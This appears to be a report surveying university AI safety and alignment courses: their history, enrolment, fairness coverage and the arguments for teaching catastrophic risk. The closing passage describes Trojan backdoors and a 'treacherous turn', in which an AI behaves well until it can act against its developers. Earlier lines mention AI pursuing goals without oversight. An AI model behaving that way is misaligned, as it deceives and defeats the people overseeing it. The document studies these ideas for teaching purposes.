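Courses dedicated to AI safety existed well before ChatGPT. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (DeChant, 2018), a spring course at Columbia, began with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the possibility and risks of advanced AI. The schedule lists chapters from the book for at least four classes, alongside sceptical articles such as Paul Allen's "The singularity isn't near". The course then covered fairness, privacy, liability, unemployment and autonomous weapons. Stanford's seminar on AI safety also dates from 2018.

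*CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (Brown, 2022), taught at Utah that fall, was about how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. It covered how systems can learn people's intentions and preferences, and included AI safety. The term began before ChatGPT's release, so the release can't have prompted it.

Such courses seem to have become more common in 2023. The instructor of a winter 2024 course on alignment believed it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course (*About This Course*, 2024). Three of the other four had begun in the previous six months. This count relies on one person's knowledge and probably excludes broader courses such as DeChant's.

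By autumn 2024, Stanford students could choose between two courses that gave alignment very different amounts of time. The schedule for the new course, CS 120, listed 16 classes with a stated subject after the introduction and an optional review. Four of them (25%) had alignment or human preferences in the title, and another was about how to supervise advanced AI. CS 329T, the trustworthy machine learning course, spent 0.64 of a session out of 10 on alignment that term. This difference would be consistent with the courses dividing subjects between them, but neither course page gives the other course as a reason for its choices.

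Separate courses on fairness existed by 2018, when the website for Columbia's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* listed "Fairness in Machine Learning at Berkeley" among related courses. The University of Toronto's *Course Offerings* includes a fall 2019 course on the mathematical foundations and algorithms of AI ethics, so Toronto may have had less need to cover fairness under the heading of trustworthy machine learning.

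Stanford has taught a course in which students detect and reduce algorithmic bias and prove results about the limits of these methods. The course page is undated, but its COVID-19 rules suggest the early 2020s. The subtitle of Centrale Lille's *Advanced Machine Learning 3* includes both "Fairness" and "Trustworthy Machine Learning".

Some early security courses may have left out fairness because these other courses covered it. This explains cuts after 2022 less well. At ETH Zurich, for example, an alternative course would have to have appeared in 2025, or the instructors would have to have learned of an existing one then, and the course documents mention neither.

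Even where a separate course exists, a student who takes only the combined course misses the subject. Harvard's course on AI safety, taught by Boaz Barak in fall 2025, is the only dedicated course found with published figures for both demand and enrolment. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, 274 people filled in a form to express interest and about 70, roughly a quarter, took the course, though some of the others may have changed their minds. To apply, students had to reproduce an experiment on emergent misalignment. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak explained that enrolment was limited to allow effective discussion and because of the cost of computing.

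An optional course of this kind mostly reaches people who are already interested, whereas one class in a compulsory course like Amsterdam's would reach every student on the programme. Students who take only a safety course can also miss fairness. Barak listed 19 questions that the Harvard course might consider, on subjects including prompt injection, unlearning and ways to explain a model's reasoning, but none of them was about fairness.

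We found no enrolment records showing how many students take both kinds of course. If most do, an omission from the combined course matters little. The size and entry requirements of the Harvard course make it unlikely that most students there take both.

### Arguments about teaching alignment and catastrophic risk

The arguments for teaching these subjects come mostly from instructors of dedicated courses. *About This Course* argues that most harms from today's AI follow directly from its intended use. For example, analysing data about millions of consumers creates privacy risks, and automated decisions about people raise fairness problems. Systems with general abilities would bring additional risks in areas their designers did not plan for or check, such as biotechnology and cyberwarfare, and might also pursue goals without human oversight.

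If this is right, extra classes on privacy and fairness can't replace a class on alignment. The argument is less convincing for robustness, because adversarial examples and distribution shift already concern behaviour that designers did not intend. But a course on robustness usually takes the model's goal for granted.

Barak gives a more practical reason in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. Predictions for the next decade range from utopia to catastrophe, and students should know what is technically possible so they can help steer towards the better outcomes. Barak planned to concentrate on measurement, because safety problems can involve worst-case behaviour or a kind of cheating that is hard to define. The course would also focus on scale, with students asking whether each risk and safety method gets better or worse as AI systems grow.

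The same instructors also describe difficulties that could discourage others from teaching alignment. According to *About This Course*, alignment research developed mostly outside universities, and many of its basic ideas are scattered across the internet in forms that are hard to absorb or evaluate. Studying systems that don't exist yet also takes different skills from those computer scientists usually learn. The instructor responded by spending about half of a full course on idealised models of powerful AI. An instructor with one free class in a combined course couldn't do that, and might reasonably wait for better teaching material.

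Some course documents raise doubts about the literature on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. According to Stanford's notes for CS 120, white men in rich countries have written much of it. The teaching team kept the subject but assigned work by a wider range of scholars. At Princeton, Hazan included a topic called "Criticism on AI risk", with readings such as François Chollet's essay on why an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, is implausible.

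*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* reports that some students asked for more encouragement to challenge contested claims in safety research. The evidence is weak, because only 21 of 69 students answered the teaching assistant's questionnaire, and ChatGPT summarised the answers. Still, the requests suggest that courses could teach catastrophic risk through debate, without asking students to accept that the danger is large.

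TW123 and colleagues designed their course for a similar audience. They wrote that most existing material assumed readers were unusually open to the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival, and they did not want to assume this of machine learning researchers. They therefore put the full discussion of existential risk in the last section, after robustness, monitoring and alignment, and encouraged students to evaluate the arguments for themselves. The introduction does mention the risk, so students know early why the rest of the course matters.

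They also connected older subjects to alignment. One of their lectures covers Trojans, models that behave normally until a particular input triggers behaviour chosen by an attacker. Security courses teach this as a backdoor attack. TW123 and colleagues were mainly interested in whether methods for detecting Trojans could also detect a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it has a chance to act against its developers. An instructor such as Cheng, who already has a class on backdoor defences, could discuss this possible use without adding a session, and the class would still count entirely as robustness.
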